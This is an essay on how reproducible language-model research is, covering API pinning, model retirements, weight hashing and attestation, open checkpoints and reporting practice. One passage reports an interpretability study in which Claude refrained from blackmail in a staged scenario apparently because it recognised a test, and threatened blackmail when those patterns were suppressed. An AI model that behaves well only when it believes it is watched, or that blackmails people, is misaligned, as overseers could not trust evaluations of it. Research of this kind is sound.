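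A list of the most likely tokens is often too short for psycholinguistics. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A model that has learned something about the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", although both may be unlikely. If the service lists 20 tokens and the last has a probability of 0.1%, a researcher knows only that any word missing from the list has at most that probability, or a surprisal of at least about 10 bits. If both words are missing, she can't tell which is more likely.

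She could instead estimate the probabilities by requesting the next word many times and counting. For a word with probability p, the number of answers needed to get the typical error down to a tenth of p is

n = (1 − p) / (0.01 × p)

This comes to 9,900 answers for a word with a probability of 1%, and about a million for one with 0.01%. The method also requires the service to sample from the model's unaltered probabilities. A chatbot usually replies to a sentence fragment instead of continuing it, so she would have to add an instruction to continue. That brings back the problem Hu and Levy identified.

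Researchers who can use an open-weight model don't need these workarounds, even if they lack suitable hardware. Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, hosts some of them on a service that returns log probabilities. The European Deep Inference Fabric, like its American counterpart, gives researchers remote access to activations.

### Studies from inside the company

The "no" for mechanistic research on closed models applies only to outsiders. In July 2026 Anthropic published a long study of the activations of its own Claude models, Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates the activations in a middle layer into a ranked list of words. Leaving out a normalisation step, the score of each token is

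score = u · (Jh), where J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation vector in the middle layer, h_final is the vector in the last layer, and u is the token's vector, which the model uses to compute its output. The Jacobian, ∂h_final / ∂h, is a grid showing how much each number in h_final changes when each number in h changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later positions in the text. The lens therefore picks out words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

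For example, if h = (1, 3) and J has rows (0.5, 0) and (0.2, 1), then Jh = (0.5, 3.2). If u is (0, 1) for "spider" and (1, 0) for "ant", then "spider" scores 3.2 and "ant" scores 0.5, so "spider" ranks higher.

Anthropic tested this example on Claude in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Claude had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern in the activations with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Unlike a successful probe, this change shows that the model uses the information.

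In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" in its activations with the one for "French". Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So a model can use a fact correctly in one task and report it wrongly in another, as Hu and Levy had inferred from probabilities alone. The patterns that the lens finds account for less than a tenth of the variance in the activations, but they had a disproportionate effect on Claude's reports.

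Access to activations can also change how researchers interpret a behavioural test. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a motive and an opportunity to blackmail an executive, but it never did. An outsider running the same test would have seen only the good behaviour. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Claude had written anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

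Outsiders can repeat very little of this on Claude. While Anthropic keeps Sonnet 4.5 running, outsiders can send it the same prompts and see whether the unaltered answers match. They can't compute the lens, swap "spider" for "ant", or check whether the published examples are unusually clear. Anthropic's researchers could do all of this on several models, and corroborated the main results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

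### Trying the method on an open-weight model

Anthropic did publish its code, and it worked with Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, on a public demonstration using open-weight models. It also invited outside experts to comment, including Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models. His contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a partial replication, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B.

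| Experiment | Claude | Qwen 3.6 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapping the item the model has picked, such as "Soccer" for "Rugby" | The new item reliably moved towards the top of the possible answers | Weak effect in the same direction |
| Telling the model to concentrate on something while it copies an unrelated sentence | The concept often appeared in the lens | Moderate success |
| Swapping an intermediate step in a question about facts | Changed the answer; in the relevant layers, worked better than swapping the answer itself | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
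| Poetry | Swapping the planned rhyme word changed the line | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Intermediate results appeared in the expected order | Failed |

Tests involving several languages and spelling mistakes did replicate. Nanda considers the core claims confirmed, but the table supports a more cautious reading.

The third row is the most important. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. If its patterns for "France" and "Paris" are similar, swapping "France" for another country also partly swaps the answer, and the experiment doesn't show that the model worked out the country first. The Claude results count against this explanation because the intermediate step had more effect than the answer. The Qwen results don't count against it, and Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and contained too many closely related pairs.

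Nanda attributes the failures on poetry and arithmetic to possible errors by his own team or to Qwen being a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can rule out that the original results were weaker than they appeared, because that would require another run on Claude. Nanda's endorsement is more convincing because he works for a competitor, though Anthropic chose the commentators and sent him an advance draft.

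Nanda raises a different objection to the blackmail result. Suppressing "fake" or "fictional" in the activations may only make the model less likely to write those words, which could by itself change how its answer develops. He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model refrained from blackmail even when it didn't mention a test.

The lens method requires little compute. Nanda's group used 25 short prompts where Anthropic had used 1,000, and a trial on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight specialised chips. Other researchers have since used the lens. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to describe directions in a model's activations, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses it to compare language models with models of images and video. Neither paper tests the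 claims about Claude.

Nanda's group also found that the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence" when Qwen read ambiguous sentences, and less often when it read ordinary encyclopedia text. One test sentence was "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally recognised the pun, but in one example, when the group suppressed the patterns associated with these tokens, the model replied with the nutritional benefits of eggs. Recognition fell similarly over 50 answers to each of six prompts, which the group had chosen because the tokens were prominent in them. The group calls the result preliminary because the intervention may just have disrupted the model, but anyone who downloads the same weights can test this.

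## Do pinned snapshots make a study repeatable?

A researcher who uses a hosted model through its API can try to keep the weights from changing by pinning the model, which means requesting a snapshot instead of an alias. She edits one line of her code, for example replacing `claude-sonnet-4-5` with `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. When a newer snapshot comes out, Anthropic moves the alias to it, typically within a week.

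Naming the exact version matters more for some models than for others. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its list of retired and current models, shows one dated version of Sonnet 4.5 but two of Sonnet 3.5, from June and October 2024. The name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" alone in a paper could therefore refer to either. Google switched its alias `gemini-flash-latest` to one model on January 21, 2026 and to another on May 19, so anyone who used the alias from April to June collected answers from two models without changing any code.

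### What the companies promise

The table compares what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI promise in their documentation. (xAI, which makes the Grok models, now calls itself SpaceXSI.) Service runs from the release date, or the date in the model's name, to the day the name stopped or will stop giving access to that model.

| Company | Promise about fixed names | Minimum notice | Length of service, with examples |
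| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Snapshots keep performance and behaviour "consistent" | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; sometimes 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5, 16 months; GPT-4o of August 2024, 29 months |
| Anthropic | The weights and configuration behind a model ID never change | 60 days | Opus 4.1, 12 months; Sonnet 4.5, 14 months |
| Google | None in its changelog or retirement schedule | Advance notice, length not stated | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 16 months; Gemini 3.7 Flash, 8 weeks |
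| xAI | A dated name means a specific release | None in its release notes | Grok 4 of July 2025, 10 months |

Anthropic makes the clearest promise, because it mentions the weights. OpenAI describes what a snapshot is for but doesn't explicitly say that the weights stay the same.

Google and xAI have both pointed existing model names at different models. Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available (past the preview stage) on August 13, 2026. On October 8, 56 days later, it deprecated the model and began routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also routed Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 that day. Google says in *Gemini deprecations* that it announces deprecations in its release notes, but those contain no earlier announcement for either model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records another announcement about deprecations and automatic routing on December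 1, involving Gemini 4 Argon, which was released seven weeks earlier.

At xAI, a dated model name did not guarantee continued access to that model. Glama's *Migrating to New Models*, a copy of an xAI guide, gives `grok-4-0709` as an example of a name for a specific release. xAI retired that model and seven others on May 15, 2026. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests for `grok-4-0709` now go to Grok 4.3 with reasoning effort set to low, and customers don't need to change their code.

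This keeps a business's software working, but for a replication it is worse than an error message. A researcher who reruns the original code gets a complete set of answers and may report that the finding failed to replicate, when she has tested a different model. With xAI, she might notice from the bill, because the company charges the new model's price. Anthropic's API returns an error when someone requests a retired model. Google Cloud's *Model versions* also describes errors when models reach their retirement dates, so Google's two services handle retired models differently.

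### The consumer chat page

The ChatGPT page offers a menu of product names, with no dated versions to pin. In *The invisible orchestrator*, the political scientist Sampaio (2025) contrasts this with the statistics package SPSS. If version 32 of SPSS calculated regressions differently, a researcher could install version 31 and get the old results.

The same problem can affect researchers who never open ChatGPT. NVivo, Atlas.ti and MAXQDA, three widely used programs for analysing interviews and other texts, have added automatic summaries and classification that run on GPT models, according to Sampaio. Two people using the same version of MAXQDA may therefore get different results if the model behind it has changed.

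A dated version of a model may remain available in the API long after it has left the chat page, so Sampaio's conclusion that replication has become "impossible in principle" is too strong for studies that use the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on February 13, 2026, as *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026) reports, but is keeping two dated versions in the API until January 14, 2027.

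After those two versions, from August and November 2024, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT three more times in 2025, but Michaelov and colleagues list no later dated version. A researcher who wants to study the flattering version of April 2025 can't request it by date. In February 2026, OpenAI also removed the API alias that followed ChatGPT's version, while some users were campaigning to keep the model, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT 4o model* describes.

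### What a fixed name leaves open

Anthropic's three faults in 2025 all happened without a change in model name. Anthropic now tells customers that if a model starts behaving differently under the same ID, the most likely cause is a change to the serving infrastructure.

The settings a study used may also disappear. Chen and colleagues' drift study, for example, used a temperature of 0.1. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and requests that include any of them now fail. Earlier API versions still accept them for some older models, so a researcher may have to pin the API version as well as the model. Google deprecated the same three settings in July 2026.

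A provider can also close a model to new users while keeping it running. Since September 18, 2026, Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, to save capacity. It says the models are not deprecated. The researchers who ran a study on Gemini 2.5 can therefore repeat it, but an independent team that has never used the models can't, even though an independent repeat is usually more convincing.

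Pinning also does nothing for probes, since the API returns no activations from a snapshot either.

### Models that researchers have lost

An early dispute over model retirement began on March 20, 2023, when OpenAI told users that it would withdraw Codex, its model for writing computer code, on March 23. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that researchers would be unable to reproduce papers based on Codex, and that a private company now controlled what had become research infrastructure. OpenAI then let researchers apply for continued access, so the company decided who could use the model to check those papers.

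Nobody can now rerun all of Chen and colleagues' comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because at least three of the four versions are unavailable. Michaelov and colleagues report that both GPT-3.5 versions have been withdrawn. Killed by OpenAI, an independent list of the company's discontinued products, shows that the March version of GPT-4 was withdrawn at the same time as two previews of GPT-4 Turbo. A reply to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, dates the withdrawal of those previews to March 26, 2026. Critics therefore can't run new tests on the March version of GPT-4 to settle whether it was really testing for primes.

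OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that it would next shut down the two dated versions of GPT-4o, on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice for what seems to be an ordinary, generally available model. OpenAI's policy promises at least six months unless safety or legal compliance requires less, and the company gives no reason for the shorter period. Tschisgale and Wulff's 88-day series of physics questions used the August version, so anyone who wanted to repeat the whole series on the same snapshot had to start within four days of the announcement.

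OpenAI gave six months' notice that it plans to shut down GPT-5 and its reasoning model o3 on December 11, 2026. Fine-tuned versions follow the same schedule as the model they started from, so a researcher who trained one of these models further for an experiment would lose her version too.

Anthropic retired eight models in 2026 up to November 30, when it withdrew Sonnet 4.5. That model had refrained from blackmail in a study Gurnee and colleagues published in July. Within five months of publication, outsiders could no longer even send it the same emails through Anthropic's API. Anthropic is due to retire Opus 4.5, which Gurnee and colleagues also tested, on January 22, 2027.

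Another company sometimes still offers a model that its developer has retired. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for models on Bedrock, as Google does for the version of Claude it manages, so a researcher can check both. Retirement dates can be hard to establish. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asks why one Google page gives October 20, 2026 for the model when another lists no announced date.

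### Three conditions for a repeatable study

Michaelov and colleagues write that providers of closed models could reduce the versioning problem by letting users choose the exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and assuring users that they can trust both promises. They know of no provider that does all three.

Anthropic meets the first condition for its API. OpenAI also meets it where it offers dated versions, though its promise concerns behaviour. Google and xAI have undermined it by redirecting requests for one model to a different model.

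Whether anyone meets the second depends on what counts as a reasonable period. Michaelov and colleagues suggest a period long enough to allow most comparisons in practice. Suppose a researcher starts three months after a model's release, collects data for three months, and needs another year for analysis, peer review and publication. A reader who wants to repeat her study as soon as it is published needs the model to stay available for 18 months after its release. In the table above, only the August 2024 version of GPT-4o lasts that long.

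The companies also don't guarantee how long a model will stay available. Anthropic lists a tentative date before which it doesn't expect to retire each current model, usually a year after release. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity. That could help a well-funded laboratory, but customers have to ask the sales department, and OpenAI doesn't publish a price or say who qualifies.

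Customers have to take all four companies' word on the third condition, because tests of a model's answers can't prove that its weights are unchanged. Michaelov and colleagues' statement therefore still holds for the three conditions together. But it understates the value of Anthropic's explicit promise about the weights, which is considerably more useful to a researcher than a name that the company may redirect.

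### Preserved but not available

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. This prevents the worst outcome, in which nobody could ever run a retired model again, but it doesn't give researchers access. Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the drawbacks of retirement. It hopes to make past models publicly available again, but has set no date.

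Preserved weights would be useful even if Anthropic let only a few outside researchers use them under supervision. A disputed result on Sonnet 4.5 could then be settled years later, and auditors could read the model's activations as well as its answers. They would also need the software that turned text into tokens and ran the model, and ideally the system prompt and filters used at the time.

### The cost of keeping every version

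Anthropic says that it retires models to free capacity for new ones, which raises the question of what old versions cost. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models, but Cursor's Composer 2.5 gives an idea. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. At two bytes each, one copy takes

1.04 × 10¹² × 2 bytes = 2.08 × 10¹² bytes, or about 2.1 terabytes

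The table shows what it would cost to store a year's versions, once they have all accumulated, at two illustrative prices. I assume $20 per terabyte per month for ready-to-use storage and $1 for a slow archive, roughly what large cloud companies have charged.

| How often the weights change | Versions in a year | Storage | Ready for use, per year | Archive, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
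| Ten times a year, like ChatGPT's default model | 10 | 21 terabytes | $5,000 | $250 |
| Weekly, as Jacobs assumed | 52 | 108 terabytes | $26,000 | $1,300 |
| Every five hours, Cursor's fastest rate | 1,752 | 3.6 petabytes | $875,000 | $44,000 |

Backups would increase the storage needed, but the company could reduce it by storing only the weights that changed. If an update changed 14% of Composer's weights, the share that reinforcement learning changed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the new values would take 0.29 terabytes. Marking which weights changed, at one bit per weight, would take another 0.13. Each version would then need about 0.42 terabytes instead of 2.1.

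Running a model is far more expensive, because the weights have to be in the memory of specialised chips while it answers. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so Composer's weights would fill almost fifteen of them. Such chips usually come in servers of eight, which makes sixteen. If each rents for $3 an hour (another assumption), one version costs

16 × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $420,000 a year

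Storing one version of a chatbot costs about $500 a year, so storing 52 weekly versions costs about $26,000 a year. Keeping all 52 running all the time would take 832 chips and cost about $22 million a year.

These costs hardly fall when few people use a model, since answering even one question requires loading all the weights. GPT-4o accounted for only 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily traffic when OpenAI decided to remove it. It makes sense for a company to give a little-used model's chips to a popular one. Google's restriction on Gemini 2.5 also concerned capacity.

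A company could keep an old version in storage and load it for researchers at announced times instead of running it all year. At the same prices, a week on sixteen chips costs about $8,000. The company would also have to pay engineers to keep the old weights working with new software and to protect a model that might lack newer safeguards. Still, running each major version for a week or two a year would cost a small fraction of permanent service, and researchers could plan their replications around those weeks.

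A university laboratory could afford the six 20-terabyte hard drives needed to hold a year of weekly versions of a model this size. The versions therefore aren't too large for outsiders to store, contrary to what Jacobs argued in 2023. If ChatGPT's model were ten times larger, keeping the versions ready for use would cost about $260,000 a year, which is too much for most laboratories but little for OpenAI. Cost is a stronger objection to running every version than to storing it. Outsiders can't compare the versions because OpenAI doesn't release them.

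### Proving that the weights are unchanged

A company could make its promise easier to check by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weights. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The hash wouldn't let a competitor reconstruct the weights, and a year of weekly hashes would take 1,664 bytes.

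If the company later gave the weights to an auditor or released them to the public, anyone with the file could recalculate the hash. A match would show that these were the weights the company had recorded when it published the hash. Researchers could also cite the hash in their papers, which would identify a version much more precisely than the name "GPT-4o" does.

A published hash doesn't show which weights the servers are using. A dishonest or careless company could leave the old hash on its website while answering requests with a new model, and users who see only text couldn't calculate the hash to check. The hash also doesn't show how much a model has changed, because a copy with slightly rounded weights and a completely different model would both fail to match it.

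Hardware attestation addresses the first of these gaps. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about what they have loaded. For a hosted model, this could work as follows:

1. The researcher sends the server a random number.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the program in the protected area. The program checks the hash of the weights before it loads them.
3. The processor signs a report that contains these hashes, the random number and a new encryption key. It signs with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
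4. The researcher checks the signature with the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hashes with the published ones.
5. She encrypts her questions with the new key, so that only the protected program can read and answer them.

The random number prevents the company from resending an old report. The encryption key ties the answers to the program that the processor checked. Without the key, the company could produce a genuine report from one machine and answer the questions on another.

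The researcher would still have to know what the checked program does. If its code is secret, a matching hash shows only that the program hasn't changed. The program might filter her questions or fetch a system prompt that the hash doesn't cover. A router outside the protected area could alter her request before it is encrypted, unless her own computer encrypts it. A model spread over sixteen chips needs protection on all of them and on the connections between them.

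She also has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. Researchers have broken several protected systems after getting physical access to the hardware, and here the hardware belongs to the company she wants to check, or to its cloud provider. Attestation would make secret replacement much harder, but not impossible.

Neither method requires a company to keep a model running. If OpenAI had attested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, researchers would have better evidence that its weights had stayed the same for 29 months, but they would still lose access on January 14, 2027.

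## What do open weights, stored checkpoints and better reporting add?

Once a researcher has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't change or withdraw that copy. Five years later, the researcher can still run the same sentences through the same weights and read the activations at every layer.

Michaelov and colleagues point out that a developer may still update the online version of an open-weight model or stop offering it. They advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded the model and, if the licence allows, to store a copy that they can share.

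Names can be misleading with open weights too. Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, where the current files are usually called "main". If the developer uploads new files, "main" refers to those instead, as an alias would. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) identifies most of its OLMo checkpoints by training step but the finished models as "main". A commit identifier, the code a repository assigns to each change, would identify the exact files. So would an SHA-256 hash of each file, which remains useful even if the repository disappears.

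### What to record about a downloaded model

The same weights can produce slightly different activations on different computers, because their software may round numbers differently. Rounding to bfloat16 changes the toy activations from (0.6, 3.1) to about (0.602, 3.094) and raises the toy probe's output from 0.401 to 0.404. A difference this small matters only for sentences close to the probe's threshold, but a large study will probably include a few.

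Researchers run models from the same family in different numerical formats. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) ran Olmo 3 in bfloat16 with Hugging Face's Transformers library. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) loaded OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 in fp16, another 16-bit format, on Apple hardware. Both papers state the format, so a reader can use the same one.

A full record for a study of a downloaded model would include:

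- The repository, the commit identifier, the download date and a hash of every file, including the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).
- The number format and any quantization.
- The software versions, the type of chip and the batch size.
- For a chat model, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the template that marks where the user's message begins and ends.
- For a probe, the layer and token position where the researcher read the activations, the labelled examples, and the fitted numbers w and b.

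Missing code can prevent exact replication even if the weights are public. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows probes through checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2. Its public release doesn't include the program that generated the OLMo 2 probe results, so the paper treats those results as only descriptive. A reader can download the same checkpoints but can't repeat that part of the study exactly.

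### Models published with their training history

Some developers publish checkpoints from throughout training as well as the finished weights. EleutherAI's Pythia, released in 2023, is one of the most widely used model families of this kind. According to *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), Pythia models of all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so researchers can compare a small and a large model at the same point in training.

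The nonprofit institute Ai2, which makes the OLMo models, released its newest fully open family, Olmicro, on November 30, 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models with a shared training recipe. The Abu Dhabi institute IFM released a much larger family, K2 Horizon, in September, as CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports.

| Family | Parameters | Published checkpoints |
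| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | From step 0 to step 143,000, closely spaced at the start (steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | Throughout the initial training; also seven from the 7-billion chat model, counting the finished one |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | From every stage of training |
| K2 Horizon | Up to 375 billion | Intermediate checkpoints, number not given |
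| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 1,707, mostly 1,000 steps apart |

These collections are small enough to archive. Even if all 1,707 Olmicro checkpoints were of the largest model, they would take about 9.2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, less than half of a 20-terabyte drive.

Measuring drift is straightforward with such a series. A researcher runs her own sentences through two checkpoints, saves the activations and calculates the relative distance between the two sets. She can then fit a probe to the earlier checkpoint, apply it to the later one and compare it with a probe refitted to the later one. This needn't take much computing. The main experiments for *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* covered dozens of checkpoints in about six hours on an Apple graphics processor.

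A researcher can also continue training from any checkpoint. She could, for example, train one copy of Olmicro on several datasets in succession and a separate copy on each dataset alone. Comparing the copies' activations would show how much the drift from each update depends on the model's starting point.

However, most published checkpoints come from the initial training, while a chatbot update often involves only post-training. The seven checkpoints from OLMo 2's chat model are closer to such an update. Ai2 (2026) released Olmo Hybrid in March 2026 and also published versions from two stages of its post-training. None of the series in the table follows a chatbot through repeated training on its users' conversations, although Meta promised to publish such a series for BlenderBot 3.

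### Following a document through training

A controlled experiment with OLMo 2 shows that a series of checkpoints can change a study's conclusion. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers inserted copies of known documents at known points in a training run and measured the trace each one left. The measurements were in nats per token, a unit for how well a model predicts text.

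In the finished model, documents from early in the run were about as detectable as those from much later. This might suggest that the model forgot nothing, even over another 45 billion tokens of training.

The researchers then measured the same documents' traces in 69 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 training steps apart, from three runs (the one with the copies, a control and one with a different random seed). A document's trace stayed at zero until the model trained on that document, then jumped and began to fade. By the end of the run, the earliest documents had kept 21% of their highest measured trace and the latest had kept 82%.

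Both results can be true if the early documents left a larger trace at first. Suppose the trace of an early document peaks at 1.00 and fades to 21% of its peak, while the trace of a late document peaks at 0.26 and fades to 82% of its peak. Both end at about 0.21, so someone with only the finished model would see no difference between them.

Even these percentages are probably too high. The first checkpoint after a document came on average 495 steps late, when some of the trace had already faded. The true peaks were therefore higher than the measured ones, so the share that remained was smaller. Researchers can't see changes that happen faster than the developer saves checkpoints.

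*LMEnt* (2025) counted the facts that a model learned and forgot between checkpoints, and found that the model kept doing both as training went on. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) studied 40 checkpoints of the original OLMo-7B. The right answer to questions about people was among the model's leading candidates fairly early, and the model later learned to rank it first. A behavioural test that recorded only the top answer would have dated the start of this learning too late.

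### Following a probe

Researchers have also used series of checkpoints to find out how long a probe stays useful. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict a model's benchmark performance from its internal representations. A probe fitted to Olmo 3 at step 200,000 still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. The first stage of training alone lasted about 1.4 million steps, so most of the training came after the checkpoint used to fit the probe.

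The result was similar for Apertus, another fully open model. A probe from step 400,000 had an AUC of 0.74 on the last checkpoint, at step 2,627,000. But the AUC of another type of probe, which used an adapter, fell from 0.67 to 0.56, not much better than guessing. So whether a probe still works after further training depends partly on its design.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the researchers fitted a new truth probe to each checkpoint of Olmo 3, using up to a million labels:

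| Checkpoint | Probe error, 7 billion parameters | Probe error, 32 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training (step 10,000 or 15,000) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the first stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

Post-training lowered the error further at both sizes. These figures show that true and false statements became easier to separate as training continued. But each checkpoint had its own probe, so the direction that separates true from false statements may have changed. Checking this would require applying the early probes to the later checkpoints.

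### Experiments on shared machines

Large open-weight models need more hardware than most laboratories have. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, lets researchers use such models remotely. *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. NDIF also offers to load other models, including checkpoints, on request.

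A researcher uses NNsight, NDIF's software, to write a short program that specifies which activations to read or change. She can test it on a small model on her own computer, then send it to NDIF to run on a large one. Many people share a model that is already in memory, and one task may take less than a second. Sharing the model avoids most of the cost of running a separate copy for each laboratory.

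The service is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits it to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. A browser version is also available for people who don't write code. People anywhere in the world can run NNsight itself on their own hardware.

The European Deep Inference Fabric runs the same software on machines at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. *eDIF* (2025) describes a feasibility study in which 16 researchers from across Europe tried the platform. It ran stably, but such a small pilot doesn't show how it would perform under heavy demand.

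On either service, someone else holds the weights. A researcher should therefore record the exact model version and dates, and keep her own copy of the files if she can.

A similar arrangement could work for closed models. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NNsight as a way to probe and customise a large model without holding its weights. A company could load a retired version of its chatbot for a week, run outside researchers' programs on its own servers, and return only each probe's accuracy and fitted parameters. The researchers would still have to trust the company to load the right version. The company would probably want to limit how many activations left its servers, since a competitor could train an imitation on large numbers of them.

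### Do the findings apply to the chatbots people use?

An obvious objection is that open models are not ChatGPT. They may be less capable, and their developers have post-trained them differently.

According to *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide to using language models to rate words, the main disadvantage of fully open models, whose developers publish the training data as well as the weights, is lower performance. Pythia's largest model, for example, scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so it is of little use for studying how a model represents the knowledge the exam tests.

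Two equally capable models may work differently inside. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from comparisons between open models.

*Represented but misread* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions in six model families, using probes that read information about a text's authorship. It measures probe performance in d′, the distance between two classes in units of their spread. At the text's own tokens, moving a probe from one version to the other usually lowered d′ only slightly, by at most 0.10 in 94% of the combinations of model and layer. At the last token, where the model forms its answer, the information was harder to read after post-training in four of the six families, on at least one set of texts.

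When the researchers copied activations from one version into the other, the activations for the text carried part of the difference between the versions in Apertus, up to layer 12, but had no effect at any layer in OLMo 2. So a finding about what a model represents may hold across families even if a finding about how it uses that information doesn't.

Probe results can also depend on model size. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probes for detecting which items a text had paired stayed near chance in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but did better in those with at least a billion. Someone who had tested only the small models could have concluded that language models don't track such pairs. Average benchmark scores can be easier to extrapolate from small models to large ones. Ai2 fitted a line to the scores of the four smaller Olmicro models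 and predicted the score of the largest to within 0.3 points.

If a finding holds in several families of open models, at several sizes and after different kinds of post-training, it is reasonable to predict that it also applies to a closed chatbot. A researcher can sometimes test this indirectly by using the open models to predict which mistakes the chatbot will make. For instance, her experiments might suggest that a plural noun just before the verb, as in "The key to the cabinets is", interferes with the model's representation of the subject. She could then check whether the closed chatbot makes more errors on such sentences. If it does, the explanation becomes more plausible, but another mechanism could produce the same errors.

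An open base model with known training data suits some research better than ChatGPT does. Psycholinguists, for example, often use a language model as a baseline to see how much of human behaviour the statistics of text can explain. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* points out that companies increasingly build closed models to be useful for work such as programming rather than to be psychologically plausible.

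### What to report

Michaelov and colleagues offer a checklist with three questions for authors:

1. Do the main claims depend on a model's behaviour holding beyond the particular run? If the paper gives only an existence proof, or uses a model to produce solutions that the authors check separately, the other questions don't apply.
2. Is the system clearly identified, known to be stable and available for others to test? For an open-weight model, authors should give at least a link and a download date.
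3. Is there enough information about the model to support the claim? Text may be enough for a benchmark score, but a claim about a general ability usually needs output probabilities, and an explanation based on the model's design usually needs details of the training data.

For most hosted models, the answer to the second question is "no", because the provider would have to guarantee that the whole system, including filters and sampling, won't change. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights fixed isn't enough, since the company warns that the software around them can change. An author can answer "no" and justify it, for example by explaining that the study is about how people use a popular chatbot. Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to treat an inadequate justification as grounds for rejection.

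Other advice is less demanding. *Large Language Model–Based Agents for Physical Activity and Cognitive Training*, a review of health research, recommends that researchers using closed models acknowledge the limits on reproducibility and report at least the date range of the experiment. Dates can show that two studies probably tested different versions, although they can't restore the old version. Most of the papers in Balloccu and colleagues' survey didn't allow this comparison.

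How much to report also depends on the model's role in the study. *Don't black box your research* (Alvarado and Hufton, 2026) uses Dunn and colleagues' distinction between models on the "data path", such as one that classifies the data, and models off it, such as one that writes the analysis code. When a model only writes the analysis code, checking and archiving that code may be enough.

This distinction helps with Jacobs's original worry about colleagues who use ChatGPT to write example sentences. If they check the sentences and publish them, others can repeat the experiment on human participants without using ChatGPT. If they also have ChatGPT rate the sentences and use those ratings as data, the version of ChatGPT matters.

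A psychologist who shares McLoughlin and colleagues' preference for open models but needs a closed one can run an open-weight model beside it as a baseline. When the closed model is no longer available, others can still repeat the open-weight part of the study, as they can with the Flan-T5 half of Hu and Levy's experiment.

### A sample methods statement

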